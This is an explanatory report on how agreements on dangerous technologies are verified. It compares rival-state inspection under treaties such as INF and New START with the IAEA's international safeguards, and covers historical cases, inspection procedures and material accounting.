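# Bilateral and Multilateral Verification of Agreements on Dangerous Technologies, Including AI

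## What verification involves and who can carry it out

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. By the late 1980s, governments treated it as a normal part of arms control treaties. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London verification centre VERTIC, lists the purposes of verification as detecting breaches, deterring them, and giving compliant states an open way to prove their compliance.

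Once negotiators have agreed on a rule, such as a cap on two rivals' long-range nuclear warheads or a ban on poison gas accepted by most of the world's states, they must decide who will check compliance. The parties can check each other with their own staff and intelligence services, or they can set up a standing international body to inspect on behalf of all of them. The international body can also accept the work of a regional, two-state or national body in place of part of its own. The inspectorate is the body whose staff collect the evidence, and a recognised inspectorate is a regional, two-state or national body whose work the international one accepts.

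In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006), a law professor and former under secretary of the US Air Force, observed that each side did its own verification under the Cold War's two-party treaties, and that outside organisations took over the job with the later turn to treaties with many members. Chayes added that governments then came to doubt the objectivity and competence of those organisations.

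### The main treaties and agencies

Most experience with verification comes from nuclear weapons agreements. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, opened for signature in 1968 and divides its members into two groups. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international checks on the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes.

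The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out those checks. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to keep the agency's help from being used in military programmes. A Board of Governors made up of member governments runs it. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the outgoing Board picks the members most advanced in nuclear technology to sit on the next Board, the full membership elects twenty-two more, and the Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting.

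The Agency calls its checking measures safeguards. The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of that state's nuclear material. An optional Additional Protocol gives the Agency more information and access, including to places the state has not declared. In 2024, 182 states had a comprehensive agreement in force and 137 of those also had a protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

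The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, making, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons. Its members created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors, an Executive Council of member governments and a conference of all members. The OPCW has authority over the whole treaty, whereas the IAEA handles the safeguards part of the NPT and the members' review meetings handle much of the rest. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) consider this broader authority an advantage of the OPCW.

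The main record of rivals inspecting each other comes from treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The last was New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor.

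### How inspectors get their evidence

Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which a state reports what it has and where. UNIDIR and VERTIC give the example of a treaty that cuts troops by 10 per cent a year, under which a state that declares 35,000 soldiers at the start should report 31,500 a year later. A declaration proves little on its own, but it commits the state to a figure that others can check.

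One way to verify compliance is on-site inspection. For example, an OPCW team may visit a declared chemical plant to confirm that it is not producing weapons. Some inspections follow a schedule the host knows in advance, some come at short notice, and challenge inspections follow an accusation that a state has broken the rules. Treaties usually limit where inspectors can go, what equipment they can use and when they can work.

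Hosts insist on those limits because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off. Mayhew and colleagues point out that detailed, current data on a country's missiles helps both inspectors and anyone planning to target the missiles. The usual remedy is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. A host may cover equipment that the treaty does not concern, or switch off certain computers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles, let inspectors X-ray a missile canister to learn which type was inside. The two sides kept the machine's resolution low enough to hide the missile's design.

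A state can also monitor another from a distance using national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which at first allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, provided for no inspectors, so each side relied on what it could see from outside. Later treaties protected this monitoring. New START, for example, barred each party from interfering with the other's technical means or hiding weapons from them, apart from ordinary cover at missile bases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia collected most of the information they needed this way and used inspections to confirm the data they exchanged.

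Few other governments could do the same. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that most states learn far more from shared international systems than they could alone. Even the United States would have to spend far more to match the worldwide network of stations that detects nuclear tests. The choice of inspector therefore also affects which governments can tell whether others are complying.

Inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness, meaning that what it declared is true, and for completeness, meaning that it declared everything. If a state reports ten kilograms of plutonium in one laboratory, inspectors can check correctness by weighing the plutonium, but nothing they find there can rule out a second, undeclared laboratory.

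Until 1991 the IAEA had in practice concentrated on declared material at declared sites. That year the world learned that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had been running a secret weapons programme, and the reforms that followed produced the Additional Protocol. The IAEA also had to look beyond declared material in South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. South Africa cooperated, letting IAEA staff go anywhere at any time to reconstruct its past production and check that nothing was missing.

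The Agency still reports the two findings separately. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024, it concluded for 75 that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. This narrower conclusion is not an accusation, but it shows how much harder it is to verify that a declaration is complete, even in states that have accepted the wider access.

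Treaties between nuclear rivals have put more weight on correctness, such as whether the number of missiles at a base matches the list. Mayhew and colleagues treat this as a basic difference between arms control and non-proliferation. The difference is one of emphasis, since the rivals also used satellites to look for weapons missing from the other side's list. Even so, a method's good record in counting declared missiles does not show that it can find a hidden laboratory.

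### Five roles that the word "bilateral" blurs

A treaty between two states does not have to be verified by those states inspecting each other, and one state can inspect another under a multilateral treaty. Making the rule, collecting the evidence, judging it, publishing the judgement and acting on it are separate roles, and different bodies can hold them.

The terms of an agreement affect how hard it is to verify. A complete ban is almost always easier to check than a limit, because a single forbidden item is a violation and inspectors don't have to keep count. This encouraged the INF negotiators to ban the missiles entirely instead of letting each side keep a few.

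People who ask who verifies an agreement usually mean who collects the evidence. National governments and international bodies can share even this task. In the 1990s, the United States gave satellite photographs and the use of a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft to the United Nations commission charged with disarming Iraq. The commission gained information it could not have gathered alone, but relying on one government can damage an international body's reputation for impartiality.

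Judging means deciding from the evidence whether a state has complied. IAEA inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which makes the decision. In a 2026 resolution, the Board recalled that Iran's many failures to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. New START had no such body. The two governments could discuss disputes in a joint commission, but each judged compliance for itself, and no third party could settle a disagreement.

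Publishing verification results matters most to states that do not take part in the checks. New START let either party release the totals for both sides and the data on its own forces, but most other information needed the consent of both. At a 2025–26 project workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, participants from states without nuclear weapons objected that checking between two nuclear powers leaves everyone else to take compliance on trust. The IAEA's Statute, by contrast, requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

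Acting on a finding is a separate step from making it. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. A single state can protest, cut off aid, impose sanctions or leave the treaty. In 1993 the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Council. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, the Council did not act on the breach. Instead, a small group of governments, including North Korea and the United States, worked out a separate arrangement and gave the job of checking back to the IAEA.

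A treaty between two states can divide the roles from the outset. The IAEA's Statute allows the Agency to apply safeguards to a bilateral arrangement when the parties ask for them. Nuclear trade has long used such arrangements. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, an agreement between a supplier and a buyer may commit the buyer to accept IAEA safeguards on what it receives. The United States and Russia planned something more ambitious in their 2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which envisaged IAEA checks on the disposal of surplus weapons plutonium. They left the detailed procedures for later, and the agreement had broken down by 2016. The right-hand column of the table therefore follows the Statute's general procedure.

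| Role | New START | IAEA safeguards under the NPT | Two-state treaty that appoints the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | The United States and Russia | All NPT members, plus an agreement between the IAEA and each state or group of states | The two states |
| Collecting the evidence | Each party, with its own inspectors and technical means | IAEA inspectors | IAEA inspectors |
| Judging it | Each party for itself; a joint commission discusses disputes | The Board of Governors | The Board of Governors; each party may still form its own view |
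| Publishing the judgement | No joint verdict; the parties control most of the data | The Board, to all members and the UN | The Board, to all members and the UN |
| Acting on it | The other party, which may withdraw on three months' notice | The Board, the Security Council and individual states | The two parties, the Board and the Security Council |

New START was bilateral in every row of the table. The plutonium agreement had a bilateral rule but, on paper, international inspectors, so calling both treaties bilateral hides the difference that matters for verification. A powerful state might accept outside inspectors more readily than it first appears, because it can let them collect the evidence and still judge compliance for itself. Many states with good intelligence keep doing their own checks even where an international inspectorate exists.

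### Three positions and where they part

Some argue that the parties to an agreement should inspect each other, because such arrangements are easier to manage and strictly reciprocal, and because a government is more likely to believe what its own people have seen. Others want a permanent international inspectorate to apply the same rules to every member and share its findings with all of them, including states with no satellites of their own.

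Others take a middle position, in which the international body would rely partly on recognised inspectorates. The NPT leaves room for this, since it lets states conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or together. The standard examples of such inspectorates are Euratom, the European nuclear community created by a 1957 treaty, and ABACC, the agency that Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991 to check that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons.

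The disagreement begins with why rivals choose to inspect each other. They may do so because bilateral verification works better, or only because there are two of them and each has secrets it will show only to the other. If circumstances determine the choice, the success of one form of verification in one setting is weak evidence of how well it would work in another.

There is also a dispute about the side effects of accepting another inspector. Doing so could spare the international body duplicate work and bring in states that would otherwise refuse to take part. It could also leave that body dependent on evidence it did not collect, and encourage other states to ask to choose their own inspectors.

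Finally, the three camps differ over how well verification survives disputes between states. Either government can end a two-party system by withdrawing its consent. An international inspectorate keeps operating when two of its members fall out, but a state can still refuse to admit its inspectors.

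## The case for rival states inspecting each other

Supporters of rival states inspecting each other argue that a government will act sooner on what its own officers have seen than on a report from an international committee. In Defense One (2020), two former directors of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out treaty inspections for the United States, wrote that its teams had done much to establish the facts inside the other side's silos, factories and bases, and that checks once dismissed as impossible became routine.

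Two rival states can also trade access. Each opens a base because the other opens one, and each can close its base if the other does. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that members of a large treaty instead commit to a general standard of behaviour and don't bargain one on one. They think direct exchange suits a danger from one known state, and that broad treaties suit dangers that could arise anywhere, such as the spread of nuclear weapons.

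A state that must grant its rival the same access it demands will hesitate to demand too much. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes a US senator who doubted that Americans wanted communists running around their defence plants. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, replied that the aircraft maker Lockheed would probably not like having Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

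Another argument for inspection by a rival is that fewer people learn the inspected state's secrets. A rival's inspectors report to one foreign government, whereas an international inspectorate recruits from many countries and answers to a board of governments, so more people could leak or misuse what it learns. Egel and Vaynman think third parties such as the IAEA can have a role, but only where both rivals trust the third party to catch cheating and keep secrets. However, the rival is also the government most likely to use the information in a war. The two sides have dealt with that risk by negotiating, item by item, what each other's inspectors may see.

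Finally, each side keeps the right to judge whether the other is complying. It can compare its inspectors' reports with intelligence that it would never show to an international board, and it can respond to a breach without first winning a vote.

### From satellites to resident inspectors

For forty years after 1945, the Soviet Union tended to treat inspection without disarmament as spying. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its own control in stages, once the checks were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and settling how to check the ban afterwards.

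Soviet suspicion had some basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union freely photograph each other's territory from the air. SIPRI accepts that the American fear of surprise attack behind the plan was genuine. It also points out that the United States then had the weapons to strike first at Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information on the targets' locations, which the flights would have supplied.

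The United States did not always want the inspections it proposed. By SIPRI's count, 20 of 22 American verification proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring, but both governments sometimes made offers they expected the other to refuse. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), wrote that President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the demand had little chance of being accepted.

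Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union set the quarrel aside. By the late 1960s both could photograph bombers, submarines and missile silos from orbit. The two SALT agreements of 1972, one on missile defences and one on offensive weapons, were four pages each and relied on satellite monitoring. However, satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) describes how Cold War negotiators got round this by "attributing" to each type of missile a fixed number of warheads that matched its maximum load.

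Monitoring from a distance could not settle a dispute over the 1979 SALT II treaty. Missiles on test flights radio performance data to the ground, and each side listened to the other's signals. American negotiators wanted to ban encryption of these signals, but the Soviets refused. Graham and Ifft (1991), two US officials with long experience of such talks, write in *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties* that the two sides agreed on deliberately ambiguous wording that forbade encryption only where it impeded verification. The Soviet Union then encrypted more of the data from its newest missiles. Washington called this a violation, and Moscow answered that the practice did not impede verification.

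In the mid-1980s Soviet leaders changed their view of how much secrecy they needed, and the INF Treaty followed in 1987. The earlier SALT II data exchange gave figures in ten categories, and people at the time considered it a breakthrough in openness. The INF database took up 73 pages and listed the missiles, launchers and equipment at every site, with coordinates. Inspectors first checked this list. An official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists records 114 American inspections covering 129 sites within 60 days, and 31 Soviet inspections in return.

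Inspectors then watched the host countries destroy 2,692 missiles. Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. International Information Programs, a US government information service, reports 851 American inspections and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors over the thirteen years to 2001.

The most intrusive measure was permanent monitoring of one factory in each country. Up to 30 foreign inspectors lived near the gates of a plant at Votkinsk in the Urals, and up to 30 more lived near one at Magna, Utah, checking what came out. The American side had pressed hardest for this, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections* (National Academies Press). Votkinsk had made the SS-20, a missile the treaty banned, and the American inspectors were there to make sure no more left the plant.

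Graham and Ifft observed that diplomats in Geneva spent two years after ratification writing another 150 pages of inspection procedures, while inspectors carried out the treaty quite successfully without them. They concluded that goodwill can make up for missing detail, but that the detail protects the parties if goodwill runs out.

START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, drew on this experience and ran to more than 800 pages. Under the treaty, American monitors stayed at Votkinsk, while Russia chose not to use its matching right to station monitors in the United States. Inspectors could now look at the front end of a missile, but only to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type.

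Russia hid the warheads under covers during these visits, and the covers for the SS-25 needed extra rules. A May 2007 US Department of Defense text lists the agreed dimensions of a cover, such as an assembled length of 229 centimetres. It also provides for further measurements, visual checks and seals so that inspectors could confirm that the host had fitted the same cover in the same way.

Anderson and McDonald conclude that familiarity with inspection lets rivals accept more of it from one treaty to the next. The order of events fits, but the Soviet political system opened up and then collapsed over the same years, which could also explain the change. SIPRI argued in 1985 that political change was far more likely to alter attitudes to verification than the reverse. New START is better evidence for the effect of familiarity, because the two sides agreed in 2010 to inspect each other's missiles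 more closely than before, almost two decades after the Soviet collapse.

### How New START worked

The United States and Russia began New START by exchanging data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and they renewed the exchange every six months. Each side therefore knew what it should find at any base. In March 2012, for example, the United States declared 1,737 deployed warheads and Russia 1,492.

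Every missile and heavy bomber also carried a unique identifier, a mark that its owner applied and could not change. If a missile was kept in a canister, the owner repeated the mark on the canister. Under START, inspectors had read identifiers only on missiles for mobile launchers. With identifiers on the whole force, a missile whose number was unlisted or belonged somewhere else would stand out.

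Between data exchanges, the parties notified each other of changes through special communication centres. Each had to report when it moved a missile or when one of its heavy bombers spent more than 24 hours outside its home country. The two governments sent more than 1,000 of these notifications in the treaty's first six months. Each side also had to exhibit certain new or converted weapons, and Russia showed its new RS-24 mobile missile to American inspectors.

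Each party could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year to check whether this information was true. Type One inspections took place at bases with weapons in service, where inspectors could check warheads, and Type Two inspections covered weapons out of service, such as stored or eliminated missiles.

A few inspections can check a large force if the host does not know which missiles the inspectors will choose. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, inspectors who picked ten at random would find at least one overloaded missile about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). This only works if the host cannot unload the extra warheads once it learns where the inspectors are going.

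Much of the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* deals with that problem. The team leader named the base to be inspected within four hours of arriving in the country. Within another hour, the host had to restrict activity there. No missile or large container could leave, silo doors had to stay shut, and nobody could begin loading or unloading warheads.

The inspectors then chose a missile. If it was in a silo, they used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm they were at the right silo. The host supplied the receiver, but the team had already tested it at known points and sealed it in its case. The reading had to be within 12 arcseconds of the listed latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres north to south.

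The inspectors watched the silo door open, normally from no more than 50 metres away, and kept the launcher in view. The host had to show that any vehicle leaving the area held no warheads. Workers could then take the front section of the missile to a closed room and prepare it out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors first checked that the room contained no other warheads, and they watched or sealed every exit during the work.

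The host could place a separate cover over each warhead, as long as inspectors could still count them. Inspectors could see the covers before the host fitted them, and could measure the rigid ones. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the missile from no more than five metres away and compare the number of covered shapes with the number declared for it. Afterwards they checked the room again for any warhead the host might have removed.

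A missile's front section can also hold objects that are not warheads. To show that an object was not a nuclear warhead, the host could use a neutron detector, since these warheads give off neutrons. A host-country escort took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them. If the average was B counts, the limit for the object's reading was B + 4√B, rounded up. With a background of 400 counts, the limit was 480.

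The formula allows for chance. Random counts typically vary by about their square root, so a harmless object would very rarely exceed the background by four times that amount. If the object's average over two readings was at or below the limit, the inspectors recorded it as non-nuclear. If the average was higher, they reported it as a fact but did not automatically find a breach. Because the test only showed that an object was not a warhead, it revealed nothing about the warheads themselves.

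Inspectors who had doubts about an object or building could ask the host to photograph it, and both sides signed the print. Questions they could not settle on the spot could go to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments also dealt with matters such as impounded equipment, inspection site boundaries and the choice of radiation detectors.

By 2020 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, or 324 in total over nine full years, so both were using nearly every visit they had. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes that verification was also cheaper and simpler than under the previous treaty. This record did not stop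 Russia from suspending New START in 2023, three years before it expired, after relations broke down.

### Rivals who tested each other's methods

Rival states sometimes disagree about how to measure compliance, which makes it hard to settle whether anyone has broken the rules. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for sixteen years, officially because nobody could measure Soviet explosions well enough.

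Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sends through the ground. They use the formula M = A + B log q + correction, where M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from past explosions of known size. The correction accounts for the hot rock under Nevada, which weakens the waves, unlike the rock under the Soviet sites. When scientists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, it gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

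American agencies adopted a correction for Soviet tests only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations based on the resulting yield estimates. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Soviet tests all fell within the scatter expected if none had exceeded 150 kilotons.

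The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with CORRTEX as the way to measure the yield of nuclear tests. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They work out the speed of the shock wave from how fast the cable shortens, then use it to calculate the yield. CORRTEX requires foreign technicians to work right beside a secret test, and an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb can shift the result by about 50 kilotons.

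In December 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to try the methods together, with one explosion at each side's test site. This Joint Verification Experiment had a 105-page rulebook. By August 1988, 45 Soviet specialists were working in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Each side gave the other data on five past tests and rock cores from its test site, and the Soviets invited the Americans to drill a hole in Kazakhstan with an American rig.

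Both sides remained wary. Americans could not enter the Soviet trailer camp in Nevada without an invitation, and signs near the cables warned that guards could use deadly force. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools and samples of local soil and rock in the crates of three Americans leaving the Kazakh site. The US government called it a misunderstanding, and the three did not go back.

The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August. Press reports put the American CORRTEX reading at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. US officials insisted the test was under the limit. They were probably right, because CORRTEX had a claimed uncertainty of 30 per cent and a legal test could easily give such a reading. The same reasoning applied to the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations.

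The second explosion took place in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined data from two kinds of seismic wave to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons.

In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules, and the US Senate approved the treaty in September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists.

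Van der Vink and Paine are less impressed, arguing that the dispute was never really technical and that opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX because it is useless for detecting secret explosions. Paine worked for an environmental group that was sponsoring seismic research with Soviet scientists, so the two had a side in the argument. But they could cite a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that CORRTEX would not do much better than properly calibrated seismology. The White House statement on the day of the first test also presents the exercise as a way to win Soviet acceptance of CORRTEX (Reagan Library 1988). The experiment is good evidence that rival specialists can work side by side at a secret site, but weaker evidence that joint work settles a dispute that politicians want to keep open.

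### What the method leaves out

When the parties to a treaty inspect each other, states that are outside the treaty and have no satellites of their own gain little. Defenders reply that treaties produce evidence governments can show to others. Egel and Vaynman observe that a state can share what it learns through agreed monitoring without revealing its spies or satellites. Treaty members without a superpower's satellites can also benefit directly. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia in inspecting American sites, which they had the right to do because they had inherited Soviet obligations. Other states gained no such access.

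Outsiders also depend on what the parties choose to publish. During ratification of the test-limit treaty, the Soviet Union gave Washington the yields of five past tests and agreed to their release, but the US government kept them secret. Researchers sued for the data and lost when the Soviet Union ceased to exist. They could check the American accusations against Soviet figures only because a Soviet journal had published the yields of other tests in 1989. The seismic estimates were accurate to within 30 per cent for the four tests that they could compare with readings from a Norwegian station.

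Defenders of such secrecy usually argue that rivals would not let inspectors in without it, which is plausible for warhead designs and missile bases. But this doesn't explain why Washington withheld numbers that their owner was willing to publish and that would have helped others judge Washington's accusations. Inspection by the parties gives each government control over the evidence, including evidence that embarrasses it.

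Another objection is that the method developed between two powers with arsenals of similar size. Anderson and McDonald note that nine states now have nuclear weapons, and that the others say they will not join an agreement until the United States and Russia have far fewer. The number of inspections alone would strain the system. If each of the nine inspected every other state 18 times a year, as under New START, each would have to host 144 inspections a year.

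Egel and Vaynman doubt that rivals must be equal to make a deal, and the INF treaty offers some support for their view. American inspectors had 133 sites to visit and their counterparts had 31, yet equal rights were enough to sustain the treaty through its full thirteen years of inspections. But both countries had large long-range arsenals that the treaty did not touch, so neither was risking its ability to retaliate. A much weaker state might risk that ability by letting a rival learn where its few missiles were, which was also Moscow's worry about Open Skies in 1955.

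Anderson and McDonald suggest bringing such states in gradually, first as observers at other countries' inspections and later as full participants. Egel and Vaynman point out that adding a third party creates further difficulties, because terms that satisfy two of the parties may be unacceptable to the third.

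## The case for a standing international inspectorate

A government with many possible rivals cannot negotiate inspections with each of them. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Covering every pair of those states with a separate inspection agreement would need 17,955 agreements (190 × 189 ÷ 2). Nobody would write them all, since most pairs have no quarrel and many of the states have hardly any nuclear material. But governments cannot know which country will worry them in twenty years, and nearly all the candidates already report to the same inspectorate.

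Governments settled the main terms of NPT safeguards together. After the treaty took effect in 1970, a committee of the IAEA's Board drafted its standard safeguards agreement. This took 82 sessions, according to the IAEA, and one dispute was over funding, because states outside the treaty did not want to pay for checks on the states inside it. Governments that joined later could accept a text that others had already accepted.

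Five later treaties ban nuclear weapons from whole regions, such as Latin America and Africa. All five rely on IAEA safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), so their members did not have to build a separate inspectorate for each region.

States without their own satellites gain the most from a standing international inspectorate. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, many of them found it highly unsatisfactory to depend on the superpowers' monitoring and wanted an international approach. The IAEA's members share its costs, and rich countries pay most of them, so a small country gets some assurance about a large neighbour for very little money.

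### Why the United States handed over its inspections

In the 1950s the United States did much of this checking itself. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, it supplied reactors and uranium to other countries through bilateral agreements that let American officials check that they were used peacefully. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called these inspections an interim measure in testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). The IAEA had no safeguards rules until 1961, and the United States did not want to delay exports. From 1956 its agreements included a clause about later transferring the checks to an international agency.

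In 1962, U.S. officials had still not fully decided whether to work through the IAEA or through bilateral agreements. An advisory committee under the physicist Henry Smyth had urged more support for the IAEA, but officials were discussing a bilateral power agreement with India. U.S. Congress' *International Atomic Energy Agency* records a congressional committee's warning that the country had to choose between the two channels.

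Seaborg chose the IAEA because he thought a multilateral system would be more efficient and objective, and might prepare the way for wider arms control. He also pointed out that the United States was no longer the only source of nuclear technology, so it could not prevent the spread of weapons by itself. A buyer who disliked American inspectors could look for a supplier with looser rules. Western suppliers had spent years seeking a common position and arguing over how intrusive the checks should be. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, the IAEA's 1961 rules gave them their first common standard, which made the American transfers possible.

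Inspections by the supplier also depended on good relations with the buyer. At the 1965 hearing, Senator Albert Gore said he had seen forecasts of a diplomatic break with Indonesia and asked what would then happen to the agreement covering an American-supplied reactor there. Seaborg answered that the government was studying the question.

The first transfer of inspection duties to the IAEA, in September 1963, covered American exports to Japan. Under the *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1963), the IAEA kept an inventory of the exported equipment and material, and the United States suspended, but did not give up, its own inspection rights over everything on the list. The agreement ran for four years, and any of the three parties could end it on six months' notice. The IAEA paid for its own inspections.

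The United States, as the supplier, also promised not to use plutonium from the listed reactors for military purposes if Japan sent it back. The IAEA agreed to check that both governments kept their promises. If the IAEA's Board found that Japan had broken its promise, the Board could ask the United States to call for the return of the equipment.

By April 1965 the United States had made similar arrangements for 12 countries. It had some leverage because it renewed supply agreements only for short periods until the other government accepted IAEA inspectors. Israel first planned to get both fuel and inspections through the IAEA, then decided to keep buying fuel directly from the United States and transfer only the inspections to the agency.

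The United States gave up information in return. Charles Thomas of the State Department told Representative Melvin Price that it would not receive the full inspection report on the Israeli reactor. Only IAEA staff who needed the data would see it, and the Board would get only as much as its work required, because many members feared that inspectors might spy for commercial rivals. As a Board member, the United States would see what the other governments on the Board saw.

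Washington therefore agreed to gather less evidence itself in exchange for a check that other countries could trust. This supports the case for an international inspectorate, although the stakes were low because nearly all the reactors were small research models and most of the buyers were friendly countries. Smyth, by then the US representative to the IAEA, told the committee that the real test would come with large power stations.

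The United States opened some of its own reactors to international inspectors to show that it did not object to them. The largest, at the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA inspected it three times in its first months under safeguards. Two of the visits were unannounced, and for one of those the agency sent a single inspector, from Argentina. Representative William Bates complained that no other country had volunteered its reactors.

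In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear industries to IAEA inspection, which helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the NPT. But the rules are still unequal. A nuclear-weapon state that has made such an offer lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA picks from that list, while other NPT members cannot choose which facilities to open.

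### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and begins sharing the design of each nuclear plant when it decides to build one. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building. They also divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where they can measure everything that enters and leaves.

The IAEA plans its checks around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure, which allows for losses during manufacture, is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). A skilled designer may need less, but people often call the significant quantity the minimum for a bomb, a mistake that the James Martin Center for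 Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* corrects.

The time a state would need to turn stolen material into bomb parts determines how often inspectors should check it.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
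| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Next comes the accounting. If the plant holds whole fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them, and the number should match the books exactly. Powders and liquids are harder, because every measurement has some error and a little material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA calls the difference between the books and the measured stock material unaccounted for, or MUF:

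MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 780. Its books then show 320 kilograms, but it measures 316 at the end of the year. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kilograms, or half a significant quantity.

This shortfall does not prove theft. The IAEA expects a relative error of about 0.5 per cent at this kind of plant, or 4 kilograms of the 800 received. That is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would question only a shortfall above 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6 kilograms. If someone had taken exactly 8 kilograms, the measured shortfall would exceed 6.6 kilograms about 64 per cent of the time.

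Larger plants are much harder to check this way. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8,000 kilograms a year with an expected error of 1 per cent. The standard deviation would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The same test would detect the loss of 8 kilograms only about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. Inspectors can draw up the accounts more often and for smaller parts of the plant, but they also need evidence that does not depend on weighing.

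A state could also falsify its books to hide the diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA therefore takes its own measurements of randomly chosen items and sends samples to laboratories. The agency's glossary lists other ways to conceal diversion, such as borrowing material from another plant for an inspection or replacing fuel with dummies.

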